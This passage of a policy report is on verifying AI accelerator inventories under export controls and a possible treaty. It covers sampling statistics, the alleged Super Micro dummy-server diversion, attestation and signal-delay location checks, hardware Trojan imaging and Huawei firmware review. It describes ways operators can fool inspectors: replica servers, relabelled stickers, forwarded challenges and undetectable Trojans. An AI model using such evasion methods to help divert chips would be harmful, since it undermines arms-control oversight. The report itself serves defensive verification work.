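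Even an accurate twice-yearly report goes out of date as the operator replaces failed chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 accelerators at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a US research facility, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the devices a year because of faults. At that rate, the example facility would replace 450 accelerators a year, or 225 between reports. An inspector who checked 300 random chips against a six-month-old list would have about an even chance of finding at least one mismatch, even if the operator had hidden nothing. The operator therefore needs to log each replacement as it happens and keep the failed part, or proof of its return to the manufacturer, so that inspectors can resolve mismatches during the visit.

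BIS could not make such visits routinely. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated, and they doubt that the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully close the gap. They would reserve physical inspections for high-risk exports and leave more of the routine checking to exporters and accredited auditors. Meanwhile, the number of licensed sites may grow. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, announced in November that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

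### How many chips to check

Nobody would check 100,000 accelerators by hand, and for most purposes nobody needs to. Suppose the inventory lists N chips, of which d are false, meaning that they are missing or something else is in their place. Inspectors check n chips at random. Each false item has a chance of n/N of landing in the sample, so the chance that all of them escape is approximately:

chance of missing every false item ≈ (1 − n/N)^d

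If the verifier will accept a miss probability of b, the required sample is:

n ≈ N(1 − b^(1/d))

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false chip among 100,000 (N = 100,000, b = 0.05), inspectors need to check about 300 chips if 1,000 are false and about 2,950 if 100 are false. Assuming each check takes ten minutes, three pairs of inspectors would need about two working days in the first case and four weeks in the second.

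The number of chips inspectors need to sample depends mostly on the share of chips the operator has diverted, and much less on the size of the facility. If 1% are missing, a sample of about 300 is enough for a facility with 100,000 chips or a million. Detecting a fixed number of missing chips, however small a share of the site they are, is much harder because the sample has to grow with the site.

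A random sample of 300 chips from the example facility would be spread over almost 300 trays in roughly 270 racks. When inspectors open a tray, they should check all four accelerators in it. They would then need to open only 75 trays if the operator has replaced one accelerator in each of 1,000 trays, but still about 300 if the operator has replaced whole trays.

Repeated visits can substitute for a large sample. If the operator has diverted 100 chips and inspectors check 300, they have only a 26% chance of detecting the diversion. Ten such visits, each with a new random sample, would raise the chance to 95%. This works only if the chips stay missing throughout, because an operator that can borrow them back before each visit will have them in place whenever inspectors check. Giving the operator little notice of each visit is therefore at least as useful as checking a larger sample.

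All of these figures assume that an inspector who examines a false item will recognise it. Let q be the chance that this happens. Each false item now has a chance of only q × n/N of both entering the sample and giving itself away, so the required sample becomes:

n ≈ N(1 − b^(1/d)) / q

The table gives the number of chips to check for a 95% detection probability.

| False chips among 100,000 | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
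|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 500 | 600 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 2,950 | 5,900 | 29,500 |
| 72 (one rack) | 4,080 | 8,150 | 40,800 |
| 16 | 17,100 | 34,200 | Not achievable |

The 16 chips in the last row match the draft treaty's limit on H100s outside monitored facilities. With q at 0.1, even a check of all 100,000 chips would have only an 81% chance of finding at least one of the 16. If q is zero, a sample of any size would find none of them.

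The formula also overstates the chance of detection because it assumes that each false item gives the inspector an independent chance to notice something. Replicas from the same workshop probably share the same flaws, so an inspector who accepts the first is likely to accept the rest. If there is a 20% chance that the operator's replicas are good enough to defeat the inspector's method, the detection probability cannot exceed 80%, however many chips the inspector checks.

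Verifiers should therefore usually spend time on better tests before spending it on larger samples. A test that always works is better than a glance that works one time in ten, as long as the test takes less than ten times as long.

### The Super Micro case

US prosecutors have described a scheme that appears to have exploited this weakness. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founder of the California AI server maker Super Micro Computer, with conspiring to divert servers to China. They charged the company's Taiwan general manager, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, in the same conspiracy.

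The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as the end user, and that a shipping firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

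Super Micro's own compliance team audited the customer in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that by then the real servers had gone to China and the defendants had filled a rented warehouse with "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of the company's products. EconoTimes reports that the team recorded 2,107 servers. The prosecutors' public statement mentions thousands of dummies but does not give that figure. The figure should be treated with some caution, because EconoTimes also dates Sun's plea agreement about five weeks after Reuters reported that he had already pleaded guilty.

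The same dummy units were allegedly used again in December 2025 for a Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors say warehouse cameras recorded Sun and another broker unpacking dummies, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacking the units in the manufacturer's boxes. EconoTimes reports that Sun allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered questions during the inspection.

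Some of the alleged deception involved auditors and paperwork rather than hardware. A summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), lists allegations that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though the customer had enough data center space for its purchases. According to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*, prosecutors also allege that a company auditor was enjoying himself elsewhere during a separate inspection he should have attended.

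Courts have not yet tested most of this. On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts covering conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026). He admitted those crimes, but his plea does not prove every detail in the indictment or anything against the other defendants. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and has said that its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

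The case has since grown. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges in December against another man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and linked the scheme to the company Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the new charges repeat the allegation about replica servers.

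If the prosecutors are right, the August auditors counted 2,107 servers but could not recognise the dummies among them. Recognising just one would have been enough to expose the deception. If the customer had left gaps instead of installing replicas, the auditors could have found them by checking a small random sample. For example, EconoTimes mentions a separate indictment in Taiwan alleging that 74 of 130 servers went to China. An inspector who asked to see four of those 130 at random would have had a 97% chance of picking at least one of the 74. Replicas are worth the expense to a smuggler because they defeat counting, which would otherwise reveal that servers were missing.

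The count was also harder to check because the servers were in a warehouse. In a working data center, an inspector can compare the count with the electricity the racks draw, the heat they give off and the traffic on their network. Boxed servers produce none of this evidence, so its absence isn't suspicious. If each of the 2,107 servers held eight accelerators, as is common, the count represented almost 17,000 accelerators, which would take tens of megawatts to run. An inspector could have asked which data center had that much power ready for them, and then gone there. The alleged false leases may have been prepared to answer that question.

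### Checks that a replica would fail

Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the indictment that inspectors should check the credentials of the people they meet against the names they received in advance, check labels for signs of tampering, and physically test that equipment works. They consider serial numbers useful for screening equipment, and attestation from a powered-on chip the stronger confirmation.

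The table compares the checks an inspector could have made on a suspected dummy.

| Check | Would it expose a non-working replica? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the servers | No | Everything about their contents |
| Reading serial-number stickers | No, if the numbers match the records | Whether the sticker belongs to that server |
| Examining stickers for damage | Perhaps | Careful relabelling |
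| Opening the case | Probably, if chips are missing | Older or broken chips |
| Switching the server on | Yes | Cheaper chips that start normally |
| Asking the chip to sign a challenge | Yes | Whether the chip that answers is in the room |
| Running a timed calculation | Yes | Whether the calculation runs in the room |

In the challenge test, the inspector sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs it with a secret key unique to that chip, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. Because the number is different each time, the operator cannot replay an old answer. A non-working replica has no key, so it cannot answer.

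A more ambitious operator could build a replica containing a small computer that forwards the challenge over the network to the real chip in another country, then passes back the signature. The inspector can prevent this by disconnecting the server from every network, connecting to it directly with the inspector's own cable, and checking for radio transmitters. The timed calculation needs the same precautions. It also tests the chip's speed, which would catch a slower model labeled as a faster one. None of these checks establishes whether somebody has modified a genuine device.

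The chip's generation limits which tests an inspector can use. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the signed reporting in NVIDIA's fleet-tracking software works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin accelerators. The servers in the Super Micro case allegedly contained B200s, which are Blackwell chips, and older H100s and H200s. For the older chips, an inspector would have needed other attestation software or a timed calculation.

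Inspectors could test a few air-cooled units in a warehouse if someone brought a suitable power supply. Trays like those in the example facility also need coolant, so a realistic test would require installing them in a working rack. An agreement could avoid this problem by treating every uninstalled chip as unverified and setting a deadline by which it must be installed in its declared rack and answer a challenge from there. An operator that needed to store spares for longer could keep a small, fixed number in a sealed room.

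In a running facility, inspectors can supplement sampling with an electronic count of every declared chip. The verifier could send a challenge to all 100,000 accelerators at once and collect the responses automatically. The operator would need to explain any declared chip that did not respond. The count shows that the chips exist and are switched on somewhere, and physical checks on a sample of trays can test whether they are at the declared site. At each sampled tray, an inspector could have a technician cut the power and check whether the four chip identities declared for that tray stop responding. If the operator were forwarding challenges for 1,000 chips to another site, a check of 300 trays would have about a 95% chance of including at least one affected tray, even if those chips were grouped into whole trays.

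An operator that knew which tray the inspector was about to switch off could still defeat this test by ceasing to forward that tray's challenges at the same moment. The inspector can prevent this by disconnecting the tray from the network and challenging it directly, because the operator then can't forward the challenge to a chip elsewhere.

### Checking from a distance

A physical visit requires inspectors, travel and access to the data hall. Avellar and Grunewald describe four cheaper ways to check where chips are, and they rate two of them as highly as a visit.

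The first uses fixed cameras that send the verifier a live, encrypted feed. Each camera has a digital certificate that identifies it and is within view of another camera, which would show anyone tampering with it. The IAEA already uses cameras in tamper-indicating housings, and in the 1990s UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at test stands for missile engines. AI has since made it easier to fake live video, so Avellar and Grunewald propose that the verifier also ask staff to perform unscripted actions. They also suggest combining the cameras with laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment, so that a cheat would have to deceive two kinds of sensor at once.

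Where fixed cameras are impractical, an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions over a live video link. The auditor might ask the employee to hold up a code, go to a particular rack, or open a server and show its serial number. Unpredictable instructions make it hard to substitute recorded or generated footage.

But an operator with good replicas would not need to fake the video. A genuine live feed of the warehouse in the Super Micro case would have shown rows of servers with plausible labels. Video mostly helps establish that a scene is real and current, while q depends on what the inspector can do to the equipment in it. A remote auditor could improve q by having the employee power up a server and connect it to a device that the auditor supplied in advance to issue the challenge. The auditor would still have to trust the employee to disconnect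 every other cable.

Random return requests avoid this difficulty by bringing the chip to the inspector. BIS would keep a registry of serial numbers, choose some at random, and require their owners to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Trained staff would test each chip and return it. Because the inspector would control the room and the test equipment, q could be close to one. Avellar and Grunewald propose starting in a few countries where they consider the risk of diversion high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. They also propose lending owners replacement chips until their own are returned.

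They expect the requests to add only a small fraction to the replacements that data centers already make. That depends on how small a diversion BIS wants to detect. Requesting 30 chips from the example facility would have a 95% chance of exposing the diversion of 10% of its stock, and would add little to the 450 replacements a year. To detect a 1% diversion with the same confidence, BIS would have to request about 300 chips, two-thirds of a normal year's replacements. Newer equipment adds to the burden because a request for one chip might take a whole tray of four out of service.

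Inspectors can check a chip's location by signal delay without handling the chip. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can be at most about 100 kilometres of cable away. An operator can add delay, which makes the chip look farther from the landmark, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light.

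In practice the verifier may have to interpret longer delays, because internet traffic takes indirect routes and passes through slow equipment. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator with a fast private fiber connection could make a distant chip look closer than it is, and that anyone who took control of a landmark could falsify the measurements. More landmarks close to the data centers would help, because the verifier could then require short delays that leave little time for a signal to reach a chip elsewhere. They estimate that the built-in software would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

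On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that providers outside the United States that rent out accelerators will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Voltgrid News. The software lets providers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It already covers more than 100,000 accelerators, about as many as the example facility contains. NVIDIA did not give a start date, list the chip models covered, or say what would happen to providers that refuse. NVIDIA will also continue to inspect equipment at customers' sites after delivery. A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make location verification compulsory for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026.

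Fleet Intelligence might have raised an alarm in a case like Super Micro's, but only late. Chips in boxes cannot respond to challenges, so the customer could have explained the missing responses by saying that the chips were in storage. That explanation would have become less believable each month, particularly because the equipment loses value quickly. This is another reason to set a deadline for installation.

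The table compares the methods, using Avellar and Grunewald's ratings of effectiveness.

| Method | Rating | What it can confirm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | A working chip in a particular rack | Cost; replicas, if inspectors only look |
| Fixed remote cameras | Medium | Equipment that looks right is in view | Replicas; faked video |
| Directed video walkthrough | Medium | The same, at places the auditor chooses | Reliance on the operator's staff |
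| Random return request | High | A genuine chip was within a day or two's shipping distance | Disruption; needs a registry |
| Signal delay | High | A chip with the right key is within a certain distance | Chips must be online; imprecise location |

The ratings make sense for export controls, where the main question is usually whether a chip has left an approved country. They are less suitable for an agreement that depends on a full accounting of the chips at one facility. Voltgrid News reports an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that delay measurements can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, which is too imprecise to reliably distinguish neighbouring data centers. A return request has the same limitation. If the operator had moved 1,000 accelerators from the example facility to a secret building across town, it could still deliver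 any of them to an embassy by the deadline, and a delay check would place all of them in the right area.

For that kind of agreement, inspectors would have to test chips in their racks, and remote methods would mainly help them decide when to visit. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar approach for export controls: continuous delay measurements, periodic video checks, and visits to sites that are high-risk or have unexplained readings. Rival states would first have to agree on who runs the landmarks and who keeps the list of chip keys. NVIDIA does both for its own product, and a government that suspected the company of working with Washington would probably not accept its results.

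## Can inspection show what is inside a device?

An accelerator that signs a challenge and finishes a timed calculation works and runs at about the right speed, but it may still differ from its approved design. Somebody may have added a component to the circuit board, put an extra chip inside the package, altered the circuits in the silicon or changed the firmware. Inspectors need different tools to find each kind of change, and the finest circuits are the hardest to examine without destroying the device.

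To verify a cap on compute, inspectors only need to check each device's model and speed. They have to inspect the hardware more closely if the verifier wants to rely on signed statements from the chips, because a hidden modification could falsify those statements.

### From the circuit board to the silicon

The circuit board is the easiest level to check, and the checks don't destroy it. In the example facility, a technician would slide out a compute tray, take off the cold plates and photograph the board. Software could compare the photographs with those of a reference board and mark any part that is extra, missing or different. X-rays show wiring in the board's inner layers and solder joints underneath chips, which don't appear in photographs. Electrical tests show whether any connections are missing or shouldn't be there.

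The harder problem is finding a reference board that the verifier can trust. If the manufacturer might be working with the operator, the reference could contain the same modification as the boards in the facility. Unmodified boards can also differ from the reference, because manufacturers sometimes switch suppliers for small parts during production. The verifier would need a list of approved substitutes to avoid spending days investigating harmless differences, such as a capacitor from another supplier.

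An accelerator's package holds one or more processor dies (single pieces of silicon) next to stacks of memory. An X-ray can show the number and position of the dies, which would probably expose an extra one. It would not always identify the product, since manufacturers often sell one die as several products by disabling parts of it. The timed calculation is better for identifying the product. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier who doubts the manufacturer's performance figures compare the device with known ones. For a precise answer, they suggest taking a chip apart to work out how many operations it can do per clock cycle, then measuring the clock speed separately.

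Silicon is much harder to check because someone can hide a change among billions of transistors. Engineers can look for a malicious change to a chip's circuits, called a hardware Trojan, by feeding the chip inputs and checking its outputs or power use. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) recommend running these electrical tests routinely because they are cheap and don't damage the chip. But the researchers warn that the tests offer limited protection against a Trojan that stays inactive until a rare condition occurs, since testers can try only a small share of all inputs. An electron microscope can reveal the circuits whether or not the Trojan is active, but only after a technician grinds away part of the chip.

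| Level | Method | What it can establish | Destroys the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Photographs compared with a reference | Visible parts are the expected ones | No |
| Board | X-rays and electrical tests | Hidden wiring matches the design | No |
| Package | X-rays | Number, size and position of the dies | No |
| Package | Opening it | Markings on the dies | Usually |
| Silicon | Electrical tests | The chip behaves correctly on the inputs tried | No |
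| Silicon | Electron microscopy | The layout matches the design file, apart from look-alike circuits | Yes |
| Firmware | Code review | Flaws in the code that reviewers read | No |
| Firmware | Reading the stored code from a memory chip | The device holds the code that reviewers read | Usually not |

### A blind test on four chips

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports the most informative public test of chip imaging. The test used four chips that Moos had designed during his doctorate, each from a different manufacturing generation. Generations are named in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), and smaller numbers mean newer, denser chips.

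The researchers could not alter finished chips, so the red team altered the design files. It made ten changes to each file at random positions, creating mismatches between the file and the chip like those a Trojan would cause. The blue team had to find the changes without knowing what or where they were.

The blue team used a milling machine and chemicals to remove silicon from the back of each chip and expose the lowest layer of circuits. This layer contains the standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. The team took thousands of images with an electron microscope, and its software aligned them with the design file. Where the file showed an empty filler cell, the software checked for signs of a working one. It compared each of the remaining cells with a reference image of the same type of cell.

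| Generation | Cells | Area examined | Imaging time | Changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 added cells. It missed three of the 24 replaced cells, all three on the newest chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, which is few for 3.4 million cells, but someone would have to check each one. Dirt caused some of them. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, a speck of dust on the 28 nm chip can hide a whole row of cells. The researchers hoped that a clean room, a better microscope and machine learning would eliminate these errors.

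Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images to test whether better images would be enough. Their software found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed, but it also raised more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65 nm chip. All four chips also contained pairs of cell types that look alike but do different things, and the method could not distinguish five of these pairs in the 28 nm chip.

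This matters because the red team placed its changes at random, while a real attacker would choose look-alikes. The chance that an inspector recognises a false item (q in the sampling formula) would then be close to zero. Dorschel and colleagues expect newer generations to be worse, though they had only one 28 nm chip to base that prediction on.

They also found that designers can fix this problem by avoiding the confusing cell types. In their test at 28 nm, this changed the chip's area, timing and power by less than 0.05% each. An attacker could still insert those cells, but the cells would no longer resemble anything in the approved design. An agreement could require future chips to avoid these cell types, but it cannot change the 100,000 accelerators already in the example facility.

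Both studies also assumed that the design file could be trusted, and Dorschel and colleagues considered only attackers who swap one standard cell for another. They accept that no practical defence exists against an attacker with essentially unlimited control over manufacturing. A state that controls both the chip designer and the factory would have nearly that much control.

### How far this is from an accelerator

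According to Ansari, the H100 has 80 billion transistors. Its die covers about 800 square millimetres, over 800 times the area that Puschner and colleagues examined on their 28 nm chip. At their pace, one microscope would need almost three and a half years to image the whole die. The H100 is also made with a process several generations newer, and its finer circuits would probably require sharper images, which take longer to capture. Assuming the chip has a billion cells, their false-alarm rate at 28 nm would produce about 245,000 false alarms to check.

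Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could speed this up by using many microscopes, or microscopes with many beams. It could also strip several copies of a chip down to different layers and scan them at the same time. Scanning only the most important parts, such as the security module that holds the chip's secret key, would save the most time. At the pace of the 2023 test, a module of one square millimetre would take about a day and a half. The verifier would then have to confirm that the module really controls the rest of the chip, since it could be a decoy, as Baker and colleagues point out.

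The number of chips inspectors must destroy depends on how the modification was made. If the factory built it into the masks, the stencils used to print the circuits, every chip made with those masks has it, and a few samples are enough. If the operator altered only 1,000 of its 100,000 accelerators, inspectors would have to destroy a random sample of about 300, the same size as for a chip count. At the H100's 2025 price, those chips would be worth more than $9 million. That loss would be tolerable for a site worth billions, but examining the chips under a microscope would take too long unless inspectors scanned only a small part of each one.

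X-rays might eventually let inspectors see a chip's circuits without destroying the chip. In 2024, researchers in Switzerland imaged part of a commercial chip from the 7 nm generation in three dimensions, at a resolution of 4 nanometres. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* says the team cut the sample, a piece less than 5 micrometres wide, out of the chip, so the method has not yet reached that resolution without damaging the chip. Collecting the data took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), although an upgraded X-ray source could in theory reduce that to one. Even at one hour per piece, one instrument would need more than 4,500 years to image an entire H100, which would yield about 40 million pieces of that size.

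The Swiss institute has also imaged a 16 nm chip without cutting out a sample, at a coarser resolution of about 19 nm. Both methods used a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. For now, X-rays are more useful for examining a suspicious spot than for showing that a whole chip has nothing suspicious in it.

### Reading the firmware

Firmware is easier to examine because reviewers can read its source code without damaging anything. They can find mistakes and some deliberate backdoors, but they can rarely show that none remain. Baker and colleagues give the example of Linux, an operating system with millions of lines of code. After decades of scrutiny, people still found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it within a few years. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about software that does very little, because reviewers can examine tens of thousands of lines thoroughly,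 and mathematicians may be able to prove that short programs meet their specification.

Reviewers also have to confirm that the code they read is the code in the device. The UK spent a decade on this problem with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010 to examine the company's products before and during their use in British networks. Huawei owned the centre and supplied it with source code, while the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved its work programme. Staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. An oversight board, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a Huawei executive as deputy, reported on the centre each year, and Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

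The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* advised the government that the centre had provided assurance that risks to national security were sufficiently mitigated. In its *2018 Annual Report*, however, the board could offer "only limited assurance" about the long term. It repeated that judgment in 2019, as Li and Soo reported in the *South China Morning Post*, and again in 2020, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

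One reason was the difficulty of matching code to product. A build process turns the source code that programmers write into the binary, the machine-readable version that a device runs. If the process is repeatable, reviewers can build the binary themselves and compare it with the one in the network. Huawei's process was not repeatable. As Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware* explains, the board therefore could not be sure that the code Huawei showed the centre was the code in its equipment. The NCSC's goal, quoted in Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*, was to make repeatable builds the norm for every product deployed in the UK.

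The other reason was the poor quality of Huawei's engineering. The centre kept finding serious flaws, and Huawei had poor control over the third-party software in its products. Li and Soo report that the board did not blame these defects on interference by the Chinese state. Accidental flaws still make a verifier's job harder, because they can be as useful to an attacker as planted ones, and a planted flaw is harder to identify among many accidental ones.

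Huawei made progress on the matching problem. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei met the NCSC's standard for eight product builds in 2020 and promised to extend it to all officially released versions of its network products for the UK. Yet the board saw no overall improvement in software engineering and security that year. Huawei was also late in delivering six of the nine hardware items the centre had requested, though the board did not think this had harmed the work.

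In 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei, and the equipment itself changed. The NCSC advised British operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it might no longer be able to provide sufficient assurance about them. In July the government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from the UK's 5G networks by 2027. An AI agreement could face a similar problem if export controls forced an operator to switch chip suppliers, because much of the earlier review work would no longer apply.

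HCSEC had advantages that a verifier between rival states might lack. Huawei had a reason to cooperate because it wanted to keep selling in Britain, and the reviewers had years to learn its products. The centre's 39 staff produced 30 reports in 2020, during the pandemic. The example facility has 25,000 compute trays but probably only a few dozen kinds of firmware, because identical devices can run identical code. A team of that size might review each kind once a year, but manufacturers update firmware more often.

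The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data center equipment, launched its SAFE programme (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) in 2023. A manufacturer hires an approved security firm and gives it access to the firmware's source code. The firm issues a short signed report that lists the remaining weaknesses and includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the exact version it examined. A data center can compare that hash with the one its own device reports to check whether the firmware matches the reviewed version. Many customers can rely on one review, and the manufacturer does not have to show them its code.

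Under SAFE the manufacturer hires the reviewers, so a rival state would want to choose them itself and would need the full findings. The comparison also works only if the device reports its hash correctly, and Baker and colleagues note that malicious firmware might hide itself in the attestation it produces. If the firmware is stored in a separate memory chip on the board, inspectors can avoid this problem by reading the chip with their own equipment. But a processor's first instructions are often fixed in the silicon, and inspectors may have to take the processor apart and examine it under a microscope to check them. Thiergart and colleagues add that the makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against, while an operator has constant physical access to its accelerators.

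### Should a rival's chip ever count as trusted?

Baker and colleagues think research could make it possible to check whether a scanned chip matches its source description, which is written in a hardware design language. They list this as an open problem and divide it into steps, in which inspectors first confirm that the chip has the layout its maker claims, then that this layout implements the claimed design. The semiconductor industry already has methods for both, which it uses to investigate faulty chips and in intellectual property disputes. Alternatively, the verifier could rerun the software that turned the description into a layout, but the output can vary between runs, and processing a single design may occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. If the verifier also suspects the designer, someone must check the design itself for backdoors.

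They describe the security challenges of relying on features inside AI chips as severe, and propose other layers of verification that do not depend on those features.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya classes digital devices as untrusted even after inspection, unless the party relying on them made and assembled them in its own country. He recommends that researchers give low priority for now to processors that two rival states could both trust, and work instead on systems in which each side relies on its own devices. He cites, among other reasons, a published demonstration of a Trojan that leaves the chip's layout unchanged and is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

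Cankaya's main precedent comes from nuclear arms control. To confirm that an object is a warhead, inspectors need an instrument that measures its radiation but shows them only a yes or no, because the measurements could reveal the design. The host has to trust that the instrument leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to trust that nobody has rigged the answer. Cankaya writes that three decades of work on such electronics failed for anything beyond extremely simple chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. Researchers at Princeton University even built a prototype around a 1970s processor with only a few thousand transistors.

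The arms control precedent is strong evidence that accelerators are hard to inspect, because arms control researchers could switch to simple, slow electronics and an AI company can't. It is weaker evidence that the problem has no solution, because no arms treaty has depended on such an instrument and governments have had little need to agree on how much proof is enough.

Cankaya's account of deterrence also gives some reason to inspect silicon. He argues that a state that wants to cheat in secret will hold back if the chance of detection, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, exceeds what it expects to gain. An inspection that caught half of all Trojans could therefore be worthwhile, but nobody knows whether inspection would catch half of them or one in a hundred. An attacker can practise on its own chips in private and use only the modifications that it cannot detect with its own microscopes.

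A harder version of the 2023 test could provide that number. The red team would need a state's resources and a real factory, and could make any modification that is hard to see, not just swap cells. The blue team would get chips from a current manufacturing generation and a fixed budget. Baker and colleagues' case would be much stronger if the blue team found nearly every modification to a small security module and other teams repeated the result. If red teams kept getting modifications through even when the blue team had the best available equipment, Cankaya's rule would be the sensible one.

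The test would also have to cover the steps from design to layout. Perhaps it could use an open-source security chip that laboratories in rival countries examined separately. If the laboratories agreed, that would be better evidence than any one laboratory's approval, because each would have a reason to look for the other side's backdoors.

Success with a small module would not extend to the rest of an accelerator and would come too late for chips already in use. Inspectors at the example facility can establish today which model a device is, whether its board has unexpected parts, and which firmware its memory chips hold. They can't show that the circuits inside its chips match the claimed design. A verifier should therefore check an accelerator's signed statements against evidence from equipment that the operator did not supply.

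## How would equipment be kept unchanged between inspections?

An inventory shows only what equipment was present on the day inspectors took it. Suppose they confirm all 100,000 accelerators at the example facility on a Monday. If a technician needs 20 minutes to remove a compute tray, ten technicians could remove 250 trays, holding 1,000 accelerators, in a little over eight hours on Tuesday. If they knew the date of the next inspection, they could put the trays back before it.

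Nuclear inspectors face the same problem, and they leave seals and cameras behind instead of counting the material every day. If these show that nobody has touched the material, the earlier count is still valid. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge. Scher and Thiergart suggest similar monitoring for data centers if routine visits would be too infrequent to catch chips being moved and used. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require continuous on-site verification at every declared cluster, although the treaty body could vary the methods from site to site.

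### Gates, cameras and seals

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union provides a precedent for watching a gate permanently. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, recounts that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years. They watched every truck that left to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah.

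Gate monitors at a data center would keep a running total:

expected accelerators = last verified count + arrivals − departures

Monitors at a data center's perimeter would have a harder job than the INF inspectors, because accelerators are far smaller than missiles and can be carried in a bag. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored would fit in the boot of a car. The monitors would therefore have to check staff, parcels and waste as well as trucks. They also could not see equipment moving between rooms, which matters if the operator has a hidden cluster inside the building or if the verifier has attached meters to particular racks.

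Cameras inside the halls can cover those movements. Scher and Thiergart would aim them at the chips to show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies one. The same cameras could show whether anyone has added cables between groups of accelerators that are supposed to be connected only by slow links. Software could flag each time somebody opens a rack, so the verifier's staff would need to watch only those moments and compare them with the maintenance log.

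Scher and Thiergart rate both measures as highly feasible, gate monitoring within two years and cameras within one, meaning that they know of no major technical obstacle. These timelines assume political commitment comparable to the US response to the 9/11 attacks, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their ratings. But their optimism seems reasonable here, since data centers already have fences, guards and cameras. They expect that international inspectors would install their own cameras rather than rely on the operator's. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access and access controls that they could verify.

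Suitable cameras may take some effort to obtain. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the IAEA's purpose-built models are not for sale. Avellar and Grunewald found a commercial camera with a built-in identity certificate, but could not confirm that it marks its footage with the time and place.

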